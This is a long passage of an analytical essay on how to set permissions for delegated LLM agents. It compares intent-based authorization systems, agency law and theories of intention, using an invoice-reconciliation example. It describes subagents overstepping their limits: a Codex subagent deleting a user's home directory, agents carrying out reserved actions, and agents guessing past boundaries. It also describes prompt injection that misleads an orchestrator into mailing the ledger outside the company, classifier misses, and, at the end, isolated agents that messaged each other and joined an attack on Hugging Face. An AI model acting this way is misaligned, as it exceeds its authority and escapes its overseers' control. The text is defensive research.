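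The method suits payments better than the manager's request. PAuth treats any model-written text as a value that no rule can predict, so the mail service would probably have to ask the manager to approve the summary for Priya. One prompt before an email leaves the company is reasonable, but an investigation with many such steps would bring back the prompts that PAuth was meant to remove.

Sharma and colleagues argue that translation errors are mostly harmless, since a wrong rule would permit an attacker's call only if it happened to contain the attacker's amount and recipient. This is convincing for random errors, but less so when a sentence has two plausible readings. If "my balance" could mean the last statement or today's total, the agent and the bank's model may both choose the wrong one, and the payment will match the rule. The researchers exclude such cases by assuming that the task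 is unambiguous.

### Which source may fill which field

In *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026) argue that no single text contains everything a permission must specify. The manager's request includes a goal but no procedure, and the recipient field in the mail tool's description is blank. Their system, IntentCap, combines four sources and lets each control certain fields.

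| Source | What it controls | In the invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | Goal, selected objects, destinations, approvals | March invoices, Priya |
| Workflow instructions | The procedure | The company's steps for reconciling accounts |
| Tool descriptions | The form of the call and the credential it uses | The fields of the ledger's search tool |
| Results during the work | Observed values | Invoice numbers and amounts |

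A language model proposes a lease, which is a short-lived permission for one operation. The lease specifies the object, the arguments, how often the agent may use it, when it expires and how far the agent may delegate it. A fixed program then checks that every field comes from the right source and that the lease is no broader than what the user authorized. If the supplier's note leads the model to propose an email to an outside address, the program rejects the lease because the manager's request doesn't include that recipient. The note may still affect what the summary contains.

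This also catches mistakes that no attacker caused. In Zheng and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to extract tables from two files and report a problem in a named software repository. The agent mistakes a table heading for the repository's name. The program rejects the call because the repository name may not come from a document.

The strict separation makes ordinary shorthand awkward. The manager wrote "Priya", but Priya's address is in the staff directory, which counts as a result obtained during the work. IntentCap lets sources mix only in content fields or where the user has authorized the selection, so the manager might have to pick Priya from a list. It reads the limits of authority from structured parts of the manager's message, such as selected files and named destinations. This avoids some of the translation because the user states those limits in a form a program can read.

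Zheng and colleagues tested the program IntentCap by replaying events from four existing test collections. It accepted none of the 3,746 security-sensitive events it should have blocked. In another set, it covered all 3,813 harmless reference actions and passed 2,554 of 2,556 applicable checks against the correct answers. When the researchers merged the four sources into one trusted source, IntentCap wrongly accepted 94% of the events it should have refused. This is good evidence that its ability to block those events depends on keeping the sources separate.

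The replay tests the program that checks leases more than the model that proposes them. In real use, an agent would react to a refusal, and an attacker would try to get a source mislabelled. Zheng and colleagues leave such attacks, and the success rate of complete attacks, to future work.

### Labels from a model, a verdict from fixed rules

MetaPermit, Ma and colleagues' system of five questions and fixed rules, in effect works out permissions one call at a time, with the earlier tool results available. It does not estimate them as a set beforehand.

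To isolate the effect of the five questions, Ma and colleagues gave the same models the same information but asked directly for a verdict. With MiniMax-M2.7, the agent completed 45.7% of tasks using the five questions and 42.0% using the direct verdict. With Qwen3-235B, the figures were 29.3% and 12.8%. Attacks succeeded in less than 1% of cases for both models under both methods, so the questions mainly helped the agent complete more legitimate tasks.

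The evidence for any single question is weak. When the researchers dropped the question about arguments, successful attacks rose from one to two in 105 cases, which could easily be chance.

They also derived the questions from patterns in the AgentDojo tasks and then used AgentDojo for much of the test. AgentDyn, an extension with more open-ended tasks, is a better test of performance on new tasks because the questions were not derived from its tasks.

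### Repeating the same request

A manager who makes the same request every month would expect the same permissions each time. MetaPermit's verdicts sometimes varied in the repeated runs described earlier, though the disagreement was often small. On average, 90% of the runs for a question agreed with its most common verdict, compared with 87% when the model gave its verdict directly.

PAuth is more consistent within a task because the model translates the request only once, and fixed rules decide every later call. If the user repeats the request next month, the model has to translate it again, and the result may differ. IntentCap's checking program always gives the same answer for the same lease, but its model may propose a different lease the next time.

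El Helou and colleagues set GPT-4o to its least random mode, which makes its answers vary less but doesn't guarantee they will be identical. A trained matcher like the one in CAPMAS should give the same results for the same text, though rewording the text could change them.

### Needs that nobody foresaw

When the subagent finds that one supplier's invoices went into the ledger in batches, it asks for ledger.export. The systems would probably respond in different ways.

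Under PAuth, the manager's sentence implies no export, so the ledger would prompt her. IntentCap would allow the export only if her authorization already covered exports. El Helou and colleagues' matcher would compare the export tool with the original request, without information about the batches, and might accept or reject it. MetaPermit's model receives the earlier results and can classify a tool as a prerequisite for the user's goal, so it is the most likely of the four to recognize why the export is necessary. But those results may also contain injected text.

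If a system cannot interpret a request at all, the safe course is to grant nothing. PAuth does this when the model fails three times to produce a valid program, and MetaPermit, under its last rule, refuses any call that no earlier rule covers.

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested five combinations of agents and models on requests that left out important details. The agents tended to guess rather than stop, and they crossed at least one boundary in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs. A program that infers permissions from the same vague request could easily make the same mistake as the agent.

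### Lost work

Comparing the same agent with and without the system shows the harm from missing permissions most clearly. Ma and colleagues did this for seven areas of work, with planted attacks in every run. The table shows the results with Qwen3-235B.

| Area | Tasks completed without MetaPermit | Tasks completed with MetaPermit |
|---|---|---|
| Office work | 65.2% | 77.1% |
| Travel | 54.4% | 69.6% |
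| Banking | 70.6% | 65.0% |
| Team chat | 67.4% | 50.1% |
| Shopping | 45.1% | 9.3% |
| Daily life | 61.0% | 14.8% |
| GitHub | 69.1% | 19.2% |

Completion rose in office work and travel, probably because attacks had been distracting the unprotected agent. In the last three areas, which are the open-ended tasks from AgentDyn, the agent lost most of its usefulness. But the success rate of attacks across all seven areas fell from 26.5% to zero. Two older defences in the same test did worse on the open-ended tasks. One of them, CaMeL, which fixes a plan before the agent reads outside text, completed none of those tasks.

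A system can score well overall and still refuse most of the harmless tasks in some test sets. In *FAVA* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a model turns the task into structured permissions and a solver decides whether they break any rule. The system made the right decision in 90.5% of 801 cases. But in one of the four test sets it allowed only 1 of 16 harmless tasks, and in another only 2 of 56. A program that refused everything would have scored 92.6% on the first of these sets, compared with FAVA's 90.8%, and would have matched FAVA's score on the second.

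FAVA made no errors on the other two sets, which had more structured inputs or came with labels. The solver seems to work well once the facts are in a suitable form, and the hard part is converting ordinary sentences into it. Zhang and colleagues also chose to refuse unclear cases without asking anyone, which accounts for some of the lost work.

### Where the test tasks come from

Researchers or language models wrote most of the tasks in these tests, so the error rates may not carry over to real requests. A manager's message, for example, might refer to last month's conversation, use company abbreviations and leave out whatever she considers obvious. GPT-4o made its tasks for ASTRA indirect on purpose, but it started from a set of tools and wrote a request to fit them, while a manager starts from a problem and may not know which tools exist.

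Most of the results also come from the people who built the systems. They chose the attacks, the baselines and often the correct answers. Each team used different tasks and measures, so comparing PAuth's 100% with MetaPermit's 54% would be little help in judging which is better.

Some tests skip the step of translating a task into permissions. In *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026), for example, researchers supply the permitted actions and resources for every task, and the service only enforces them. Such a test can show what correct permissions achieve but not how often a program would find them.

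### Tests with subagents

Few tests involve delegation. Zheng and colleagues included handovers between agents as one of five kinds of checkpoint, but ran only 38 checks across all five. Xiong, Ji and colleagues (2026) studied delegation more fully in *ClawArena-Team*. They had twelve models act as orchestrator in 41 simulated projects, with files that the orchestrator could not read itself. The orchestrator had to create subagents and choose the tools and files for each.

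Xiong and colleagues measured precision as the share of granted tools or files that a subagent used. The best model for files, Claude Fable 5, scored 49.2%, so its subagents did not open about half of the files they were granted. Models were better at choosing tools, and most scored between 67% and 80%.

This measure can give a higher score to worse behaviour. If the orchestrator gives the invoice subagent twelve monthly files and the subagent opens only March, precision is 1/12, or 8%, but it rises to 100% if the subagent reads all twelve for no reason. Missing permissions don't affect the measure and show up only indirectly, when a task fails.

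*From Procedures to Permissions* used the same test to find out whether training helps. The researchers started from Agent Skills, packages of instructions that describe the steps of a job and the tools and files for each step. A model turned these into tasks and carried them out with subagents, granting each subagent what its step required. The researchers kept the 2,871 of 4,413 runs that another model judged sound, removed the step-by-step procedures from them, and trained a smaller model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, on what remained of those runs.

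| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Precision for tools | 59.9% | 73.3% |
| Precision for files | 35.4% | 59.5% |
| Tasks completed | 45.0% | 56.6% |

The trained model granted fewer unused files and completed more tasks, so at this level of skill, reducing excess permissions doesn't have to mean withholding needed ones. Training on two other datasets, which teach cooperation between agents and general tool use, lowered the precision for files to 22.4% and 24.1%, so learning to delegate apparently doesn't by itself teach a model to limit the permissions it grants.

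Longer chains would be harder to handle. Attenuation prevents a later agent from restoring a missing permission, even if a program translates that agent's own task accurately. Each handover also replaces the manager's words with another agent's summary. El Helou and colleagues therefore note that matching along a chain would require some way to preserve the context of the original request.

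## Whose intent should set the limit?

The manager asked why the March invoices do not match the ledger. Suppose the orchestrator words the subtask as "reconcile the ledger". Accountants use "reconcile" for comparing two sets of records and explaining the differences, but the word can also cover posting the entries that remove those differences. A program that derives permissions from the subtask could therefore include ledger.write based on a valid reading of the subtask, even though the manager never asked anyone to change the ledger.

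At least four intents could set the subagent's limit, and they disagree about that permission:

| Whose intent | In the invoice example | Does it support ledger.write? |
|---|---|---|
| The manager's | Learn why the figures differ | No |
| The company's | Keep the ledger accurate, with corrections only by accountants | No |
| The orchestrator's, as worded | "Reconcile the ledger" | On one reading |
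| The subagent's own | Perhaps to finish the job by adding missing entries | Yes |

The company's intent mostly limits the subagent's permissions, but it can also add to them. If a standing rule told assistants to correct rounding differences of less than a dollar, the subagent could have a good reason to write to the ledger even though the manager never mentioned it. That permission would come from the company's rule and should be as narrow as the rule, whatever verb the orchestrator used.

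The limit can be based on the manager's instructions or the orchestrator's, but not on the subagent's own aim, which the limit exists to contain. The orchestrator's instructions are more specific, and the subagent will act on them, so a program can more easily derive permissions from them.

### The rewritten subtask

Claude Code has an "auto mode" in which a language-model classifier allows or blocks risky tool calls in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains why a classifier that checks only the subagent is easy to mislead. Inside the subagent, "the orchestrator's instruction is the user message", so whatever the orchestrator asked for looks authorized. Anthropic therefore also runs the classifier when the orchestrator delegates a subtask. At that point the classifier can still identify the subtask as the orchestrator's choice, and it can block the delegation.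 The classifier runs again when the subagent returns its results, in case something the subagent read has misled the subagent, but this check only adds a warning.

Now suppose the supplier's note has already misled the orchestrator, which writes the subtask "export the March ledger and mail it to the auditors" and gives an outside address. A program that narrows permissions to this wording would grant ledger.export and mail.send and withhold the other three. These are exactly the permissions that the subtask requires and that the attacker needs. The more accurately a program narrows permissions to a misled orchestrator's wording, the better they fit the attack.

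The manager's limits can also disappear without an attacker. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recounts an incident from July 2026 in which a user asked OpenAI's Codex to clean up one project directory, and a subagent deleted most of the user's home directory. The paper measures how often delegation loses a user's limits, using 600 ordinary office tasks with no injected text or malicious agents. Each task reserves certain actions for the user. In one, the user wants an agent to check pending vendor payments and prepare a batch, but nothing may be paid or posted to the ledger until she approves. The tools for paying and posting are still available.

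| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Tasks with a reserved action carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisors above workers, one to three levels | 93.9–98.6% | 2.7–19.8% |
| Two to eight agents of equal rank | 85.7–87.0% | 0.6–0.8% |

A single agent with the same tasks and tools carried out a reserved action in at most 1% of tasks. The rate rose with each added level of supervisors, from 2.7% with one level to 19.8% with three, which fits the idea that limits weaken as each supervisor restates the task. But the number of agents and handovers also rose, so Xu and colleagues don't attribute the increase to depth alone. The invoice example has the riskier arrangement, with an orchestrator above its subagents.

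### Checking a subtask against the original request

The obvious remedy is to check that each subtask's permissions are a subset of its parent's and that the manager's original request justifies them. The email to the supposed auditors passes the first check but fails the second, because the manager asked only for a summary to be sent to Priya.

Xu and colleagues tested two defences. The first compares each pending call with the user's original request. The second passes a policy down the chain of agents, and each agent may narrow it but not widen it. Comparing calls with the request reduced unauthorized actions in all six model configurations and lowered task completion by 1.6 percentage points overall. Passing a policy down blocked up to 54.5% of the calls that the tasks required, and completion fell by as much as 36.3 percentage points. Some agents probably narrowed the policy too far,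 and later agents could not widen it again.

This is good evidence for checking against the user's original request, but the tasks made that fairly easy. Their users state explicitly what they don't allow, so a check that rereads the request finds the prohibition. The manager's request contains no such statement, so a program would have to infer from "find out why" that she did not want corrections, and it would get this wrong more often.

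Legitimate subtasks also often look nothing like the request. To explain the mismatch, the orchestrator might ask a subagent to convert the dates on scanned invoices into one format, or to list the account codes a supplier has used since January. Neither instruction refers to a mismatch, and the second isn't limited to March. A check that looks for similar wording would probably refuse both. A better check has to determine whether the subtask is a sensible way to achieve the manager's goal, which may depend on what the orchestrator has found so far.

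The orchestrator could explain the connection. *SearchSwarm* (2026), a system for long research tasks, has the main agent state in its brief why the subtask matters to the overall question, what it has established and what remains uncertain, because the subagent receives only that brief. A similar brief would show both the subagent and a checking program that "reconcile" serves an explanation. But the orchestrator writes the brief, and an orchestrator that has followed the supplier's note can write a convincing reason for mailing the ledger. A careful checker should therefore distrust the explanation, even though an unfamiliar but legitimate subtask may need it to be approved. For this reason, Anthropic removes the agent's own prose before the classifier reads the record, leaving only the user's messages and the tool calls.

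One way to handle this is to base the strictness of the check on what the subtask does. Claude Code allows file reads and searches without running the classifier. Similarly, the company could accept a loose connection to the manager's request for subtasks that only read, but require clear support in her own words for any that write, export or send.

Clear support is hard to judge, however, even from the user's own words. Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorized, and it missed 17% of them, though the sample is too small for a precise rate. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated something in the session as consent. One user had said "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier took this to cover overwriting the project's shared history, which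 is the same error as reading "reconcile" as permission to post entries.

### A directory may identify Alice, but a document may not add Bob

Some details have to come from sources other than the manager's request. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user lets an agent send a report to a partner company's contact. A trusted directory lists Alice as the contact, but a document the agent retrieves contains an instruction to copy in Bob as well. Both texts are relevant to who should receive the report, but the directory identifies the contact the user has already allowed, while the instruction would add a recipient she hasn't.

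Zhou and Zhang call the directory entry evidence, not authority to extend what the user has allowed. A user can grant such authority beforehand, for example by telling the agent to follow the instructions on her manager's task list within certain limits. Without that grant, neither the list's wording nor its place in the company's files would give it authority.

Even if a program restricts the form of an answer, it must still check that the source has the authority to approve the action. Suppose a program asks a source whether a draft is approved for release outside the company, and accepts only "yes" or "no". That answer has no room for an injected instruction, but a "yes" from the wrong source can still send confidential data to outsiders.

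Delegation makes the two harder to tell apart. The invoice subagent might report to the orchestrator: "The supplier's entries are batched, and finance has approved an export." The first claim is an observation from the ledger. The second may come from a note on an invoice, but the summary presents both in the same way. Zhou and Zhang suggest linking each claim in a summary to its original source and recording which decisions that source may influence. A checking program could then accept the observation about batches but look for an actual approval before allowing the export. They propose this as a direction for research and report no tests.

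### When the manager changes her mind

Even the manager's own instructions may be out of date. Suppose she first asks the assistant to correct obvious typing errors in the ledger while it looks for the mismatch, but later tells it to leave the ledger alone and only report. The first message, which justified ledger.write, is still in the orchestrator's context.

Models handle such changes badly. In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) turned tasks with checkable answers into conversations in which a simulated user adds, replaces and withdraws requirements. Eight models completely solved 58% to 64% of 125 tasks when they received the final version in one message, but only 18% to 26% in the conversations with the most changes. Length explains little of this drop. The average score was 0.778 for a single message, 0.734 for conversations in which the user changed nothing,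 and 0.469 for equally long conversations with changes. Some failures may come from missing a new requirement rather than following an old one, and the overall scores don't distinguish between the two.

Zhang and colleagues also gave a model a running list of the requirements still in force. Its average score rose from 0.367 to 0.467, or to 0.549 when the list was guaranteed to be correct. Both scores are still well below the score for a single message, so telling an agent what currently applies does not fully cancel the effect of what it read before. A subagent started after the change may do better, because its context doesn't have to include the withdrawn instruction. Either way, a permission the manager has withdrawn should be removed from the credentials as well as the conversation.

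The cautious way to do that is to cancel everything and ask again, which wastes her time on decisions she hasn't changed. *Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that cancels only what the change affects. It keeps a graph with separate entries for what the user has authorized, facts from trusted sources, and whatever follows from the two. In the paper's example, a user books flights for two passengers and sets a price limit of $100. The limit is an authorization, the current fare of $80 is a fact, and the proposed payment depends on both. If the fare rises to $120, the system recalculates the payment, which then matches the current fare but is no longer authorized.

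Let Δ be the entries that a change alters directly and D(Δ) everything that depends on them. The system rechecks

I = Δ ∪ D(Δ)

and leaves every other entry as it was. When passenger B's date changes, B's selected flight goes back for checking, while A's booking keeps its authorization. The system then allows the action, blocks it because of a business rule that the user cannot waive, or asks for what is missing. It requests only the items from which the rest would follow. For the $120 fare it would show the user the extra $20 and ask whether to raise B's limit. In the invoice example, withdrawing the request for corrections would remove ledger.write, which depended on it. The two read permissions depend on the question about March and would stay.

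Wang and colleagues tested three models on 164 simulated airline and retail tasks. Out of 492 runs, the number with an unsafe change fell from 75 to 8, and the share of completed tasks rose or stayed level in five of the six combinations of model and domain. On the airline tasks, the share completed safely was 4 to 10 percentage points lower with a version that cancelled all authority after each change and requested everything missing.

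They also built a scripted test with repeated and simultaneous changes. When the user answered at most four requests per case, the system finished 91.7% of cases safely, compared with 25% for a version that restarted authorization each time. A version that reused old approvals without checking them also finished 25% of cases safely, and it took an unsafe action in 702 cases.

Developers have to specify in advance which facts and permissions each action depends on. This is manageable for flight bookings, where a price limit affects little besides the payment. It is harder for a request like "find out why the figures differ", because the orchestrator decides which steps are needed, and a link missing from the graph would leave a withdrawn permission in force. The airline and retail tests also used a model to simulate the users, and real managers are less consistent about what they have withdrawn.

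### What the law of agency says

Courts have long had to decide how far one person, the agent, may go when acting for another, the principal. American courts often consult the Restatements, summaries of case law by the American Law Institute, an association of lawyers and judges. Under the *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), agents have actual authority for an act if they reasonably believe, from what the principal has expressed to them, that the principal wants it done. A wish the principal kept private creates no authority, and neither does an agent's unreasonable reading of what the principal expressed.

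Authority also covers acts "necessary or incidental" to the principal's objectives. In an example from OpenCasebook's *Agency*, a teaching text, someone who agrees to drive a package across the country may buy gasoline at the principal's expense but not a gaming system. This standard suits subtasks better than asking whether an act resembles the task, since buying gasoline doesn't resemble delivering a package, and listing account codes doesn't resemble explaining a mismatch. Under this standard, the manager's request covers searching the ledger and probably exporting the batch entries, but not posting corrections, because she can have her explanation without them.

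The law also lets an agent appoint a subagent, but only with authority to do so, and makes the agent responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. The subagent is then an agent of both the principal and the agent who appointed it. Software delegation doesn't create this link between principal and subagent by default. Tomašev and colleagues point out that if A delegates to B and B to C, A may have an agreement with B but none with C, and may have to rely on B to monitor C. The company would have to build the link itself, for instance by passing the manager's request along with the subtask.

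Without that connection, the legal standard can give the wrong answer. It depends on what a reasonable person in the agent's position would have understood, and a subagent may have received only the words "reconcile the ledger". A reasonable clerk who heard only that might well post corrections.

Under agency law, a principal's withdrawal of authority takes effect once the agent has notice of it. Authority also ends when the agent should realize from the circumstances that the principal would no longer agree. A third party may still be entitled to rely on what the American Law Institute calls apparent authority if something the principal did leads it to reasonably believe that the agent still has permission. An outside service is in much the same position when a token remains valid after the manager has cancelled the task.

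But the comparison has limits, and legally it may not apply at all. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes the Restatement's comment that a computer program cannot be a principal or an agent at common law, and cites scholars for and against that view. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) stresses that human agents agree to act under the principal's control and owe the principal loyalty, but software makes no such agreement. The rule that an appointing agent is responsible for its subagent also has little effect when the appointing agent is a program, because a program has nothing to lose.

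The standard of reasonable understanding depends on a delegate who can stop and think. In their draft *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report* for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, Bucci and Lu note that older rules assumed human delegates who could interpret an ambiguity, ask about it or decline to act. They conclude that automated delegates need their limits spelled out. A gateway also has to decide before the call goes through, whereas a court judges what was reasonable after the event and with witnesses.

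*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) offers a sensible compromise by treating agency law as a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet, without applying it directly. Used this way, agency law supports judging a subtask by what the manager expressed, read in context, and does not let the orchestrator expand that by rewording it.

### Inferring intent or asking for it

Someone still has to read the manager's words in context. A model can infer what she wants, or she can state it herself through written policies, approvals and limits on what an agent may reach. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, from May 2026, argues that her own statements have to come first and that models should only assist. Its case rests on five reasons:

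- Requests are imprecise. A user who writes "read the file and follow its instructions" has authorized whatever an attacker puts in the file.
- Some of the missing information exists only in the user's head, so no model can supply it, however capable.
- An attacker who can mislead the agent may be able to mislead the model that checks it.
- A rule that allows reading within one folder gives the same answer every time, while a model that has to decide whether a file is relevant to a bug can be wrong or manipulated.
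- None of the 21 commercial and open-source systems examined in April 2026 used a model to check actions against the user's request, but at least 14 used each of the three main ways of asking people.

The point about missing information is the strongest. If the manager has not decided whether she wants corrections, or has decided and not said so, a better model will still have to guess. The argument from industry practice is weaker than it was. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the classifier became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August, four months after the count. The count of zero out of 21 reflected what companies were ready to ship at the time, and it was never good evidence of what models cannot do.

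Anthropic also has evidence against relying on people. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, a research company replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, and the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. However, Anthropic sells the product, and the testers had less to lose than a manager whose ledger is at stake, because they weren't working on their own projects. The study tested whether people notice danger in the middle of a long session, so it provides little evidence about whether a model knows better than the manager what she asked for.

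*Reframing LLM Agent Security* partly concedes that direct statements also have a weakness. Few users can write formal rules, so products let them write policies in ordinary language, and a model then has to interpret the policy instead of the request. The folder rule needs no interpretation only because it ignores the task. A manager who permits "read and write access to the ledger" has stated the permission precisely, but she hasn't said whether the agent needs to write to the ledger to answer today's question.

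What an agent asks users to approve seems to matter as much as whether it asks. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of prompts for single actions but reject 39% of the plans it presents. A plan is closer than a shell command to what a user has in mind, and plans come up less often, so approval fatigue is less likely to set in. *Reframing LLM Agent Security* similarly recommends that a model look for ambiguities before the work starts, while the user is still thinking about the task, and draft a policy for the user to edit.

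For the invoices, the assistant could ask the manager at the outset whether to correct the ledger or only explain the differences. The answer would settle whether later subtasks may use ledger.write, whatever verb the orchestrator uses to describe them. It would not settle whether they may use ledger.export, because the batched invoices turn up only during the work.

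## Can anyone tell what an agent intended?

Once someone has decided whose purpose counts, a gateway can refuse calls outside that purpose without anyone working out why the subagent made them.

The subagent's aim matters more when a call is within its permissions but looks odd. Suppose the company gave the subagent ledger.read without limiting the permission to March, and the subagent reads the whole year. It may have been looking for March invoices that someone entered late. It may not have noticed that the search tool returns the whole year unless the caller sets a date. Or the supplier's note may have led it to collect the ledger for an outsider. The call looks the same in all three cases, but the company would want to ignore it in the first, repair the tool in the second and treat the third as an attack. If ledger entries later leak, someone will also ask who was responsible.

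Some researchers avoid the word "intend" for language models. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, acknowledge the warnings against such language but define intention in a way that observers can test through behaviour, without settling what the model is like inside.

### One call, several descriptions

In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe argued that an act is intentional under some descriptions and not under others. The wide read is a single tool call, but all of these descriptions could be true of it:

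- The subagent searched the ledger.
- It read eleven months that nobody had asked about.
- It brought payroll entries into its own input.
- It collected the ledger for an outsider.

Anscombe tells the descriptions apart by asking the person "Why?" Someone accepts that they were reading the other months on purpose if they answer "I was looking for late entries," but not if they answer "I didn't know I was doing that." So whether the subagent read the ledger intentionally depends on how the act is described. An accusation of "deliberately accessing payroll data" in an incident report may rest on a description that had no bearing on why the subagent made the call.

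Asking a language model afterwards what it intended by a tool call is less informative than asking a person what they intended by an action. The model's answer is new text, and it can give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the call. What the model wrote before the call is better evidence.

### Purpose as part of a plan

Hospital auditors face a similar problem. Under US health privacy rules, a physician may open a patient's record only for certain purposes, such as treatment or billing, so the auditor has to work out what each access was for. In *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies*, Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2011) argue that an action is for a purpose if the person chose it while planning to achieve that purpose, even if the plan fails. For example, a test that a physician orders to reach a diagnosis is for the diagnosis even if it finds nothing.

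They model the plan as a Markov decision process, a standard way to describe a series of choices with partly random results. In each state q, the planner chooses an action a and receives a reward r(q, a), which measures how well the action serves the purpose in question. A plan σ specifies an action for every state. Its value is

V(σ, q) = r(q, σ(q)) + γ Σ P(q′ | q, σ(q)) V(σ, q′),

where P is the probability that the action leads to state q′, the sum covers all possible next states, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. If only one purpose motivates the planner, its actions must belong to a plan with the highest possible value.

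An optimal plan could still contain pointless steps, so Tschantz and colleagues exclude redundant actions. An action is redundant if the rest of the sequence would have achieved the goal without it. Requiring that an action not be redundant is weaker than requiring that it be necessary. A physician who has to consult one of two specialists doesn't need either one in particular, but the consultation she chooses is still for the diagnosis, because the rest of her plan would fail without it.

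For the invoice subtask, the reward could be the number of missing invoices that the subagent lists correctly. If the company always enters invoices in the month they are dated, the March entries are enough and reading the other eleven months is redundant. If entries are sometimes late, reading April could improve the list, and that is the purpose of the read even when it finds nothing. Reading January is hard to explain in either case, since few companies enter an invoice two months before its date.

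The redundancy test works less well if one search returns the whole year. Removing that search would also remove the March data the task needs, so the search isn't redundant, even though a narrower one would have been just as good. To catch this, the auditor would have to include a penalty for unneeded data in the reward.

An auditor normally sees an agent's actions but not its plan. Tschantz and colleagues conclude that the auditor can never be sure what an action was for, because the same action can serve different purposes, but can sometimes rule a purpose out. For example, if a physician orders a test that is not part of any best plan for treating the patient, the auditor can conclude that the test was not ordered for treatment.

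Violations are easier to prove when a company's rule names the permitted purpose instead of a forbidden one. If the rule is "use the ledger only for reconciliation", an auditor can prove a violation by ruling out reconciliation. If it is "do not use the ledger for marketing", ruling out marketing proves only that the agent complied. To prove a violation, the auditor would have to show that the agent used the ledger for marketing, which can seldom be done from its actions alone.

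The method assumes that the agent under investigation plans well, which is a strong assumption for a language model. A careless subagent and one working for an outsider would both fail the test if they read January. Failing therefore shows that the read did not serve the list, but not why the agent made it. Tschantz and colleagues also acknowledge that most people pursue several purposes at once, which their model can handle only in some cases.

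### What would have changed the choice

In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) define intention causally. They start from the idea that an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action not affected that outcome.

Under Ward and colleagues' slightly different definition, an agent intended an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under another action would have made the other action just as good. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. He intended to collect the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if he were certain to get the money anyway. But he would still start it if Alice's car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so he did not intend to destroy the car, even though he knew he would.

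We can apply the same test to the subagent with invented numbers. Suppose its choices reflect a value of 10 for a complete list and 6 for a list without the late entries, and that the extra work of reading the whole year subtracts 1. Reading the whole year is then worth 10 − 1 = 9 and reading only March is worth 6, so the subagent reads the whole year, including some entries about payroll.

| Outcome guaranteed for the March-only read | Value of the March-only read | Value of the wide read | Did the subagent intend this outcome? |
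|---|---|---|---|
| A complete list | 10 | 9 | Yes |
| Payroll entries in its input | 6 | 9 | No |

Means count as well as ends. If the subagent needs the April entries to complete the list, it intends to read them.

What an agent intended also depends on what it believed. Ward and colleagues discuss a man who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. He wanted his uncle dead but did not intend to kill him in that way. Similarly, a subagent that believed the search tool would return only March's results did not intend to read the whole year's.

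Checking one outcome at a time can miss an intention when the agent has two reasons to act, each sufficient on its own. Suppose the subagent reads the year both to complete the list and to carry out an audit that nobody requested. Guaranteeing only one of these outcomes would not stop it, because the other would still give it a reason to read the year. Both definitions therefore look for the smallest set of outcomes that, if all were guaranteed, would remove the agent's reason to act.

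Whether an outcome counts as intended also depends on the alternative action. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intended both outcomes if the alternative was not working, but only to impress her if the alternative was a job that paid the same and would have pleased his parents instead. For the subagent, the useful alternative is reading March alone, because that comparison isolates whatever it wanted from the other eleven months. Comparing its action with doing nothing would show only that it wanted to make the list.

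Each account needs different evidence:

| Account | Question about the wide read | What someone would have to observe |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional under a description | How did the subagent understand the call? | What it wrote before the call |
| Purpose as planning | Could the read belong to a best plan for the list? | The sequence of calls, what the subagent knew at each step, and how the company enters invoices |
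| Causal intention | Would the subagent have read only March if a given outcome had been certain anyway? | Its beliefs, values and alternatives, or its behaviour in reruns |

### How often a wide read is suspect

Whichever account it uses, the company also has to allow for how often subagents read widely in ordinary work. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1% of runs serve an end other than the subtask. The wide read occurs in 90% of those runs and in 10% of ordinary ones. Out of 1,000 runs:

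| Kind of run | Runs | Wide reads |
|---|---|---|
| Serves another end | 10 | 9 |
| Ordinary | 990 | 99 |
| Total | 1,000 | 108 |

Only 9 of the 108 wide reads, or 1 in 12, come from runs that serve another end. In general terms,

P(other end | wide read) = (0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) = 1/12.

A gateway that blocked every wide read would stop nine of the ten bad runs, but it would interrupt eleven ordinary runs for each bad one it stopped.

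A second sign can change the odds considerably. Suppose that, after a wide read, an attempt to send mail is 100 times as common in runs that serve another purpose as in runs that serve the stated one. Such an attempt then raises the odds that the run serves another purpose from 1:11 to 100:11, a probability of about 90%.

The company can also make a wide read more informative by repairing the search tool. If only 1% of ordinary runs then read the whole year, about 10 ordinary runs would do so alongside the 9 suspect runs, which would make up nearly half of all wide reads.

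In practice, the company would rarely know the 1% figure, and it would not apply to every run. For example, if investigators found an injected instruction in one supplier's invoice and knew that half the subagents that opened the invoice had obeyed it, a wide read by any subagent that had opened the invoice would be suspect nine times out of ten.

### The Hugging Face investigation

Investigators had to infer the motives of many agents after an attack in July 2026. OpenAI had been running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to break into a target program using one specified weakness. The test's developers estimate that this is impossible for 30% to 40% of the targets. Agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them then took part in the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models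 and datasets.

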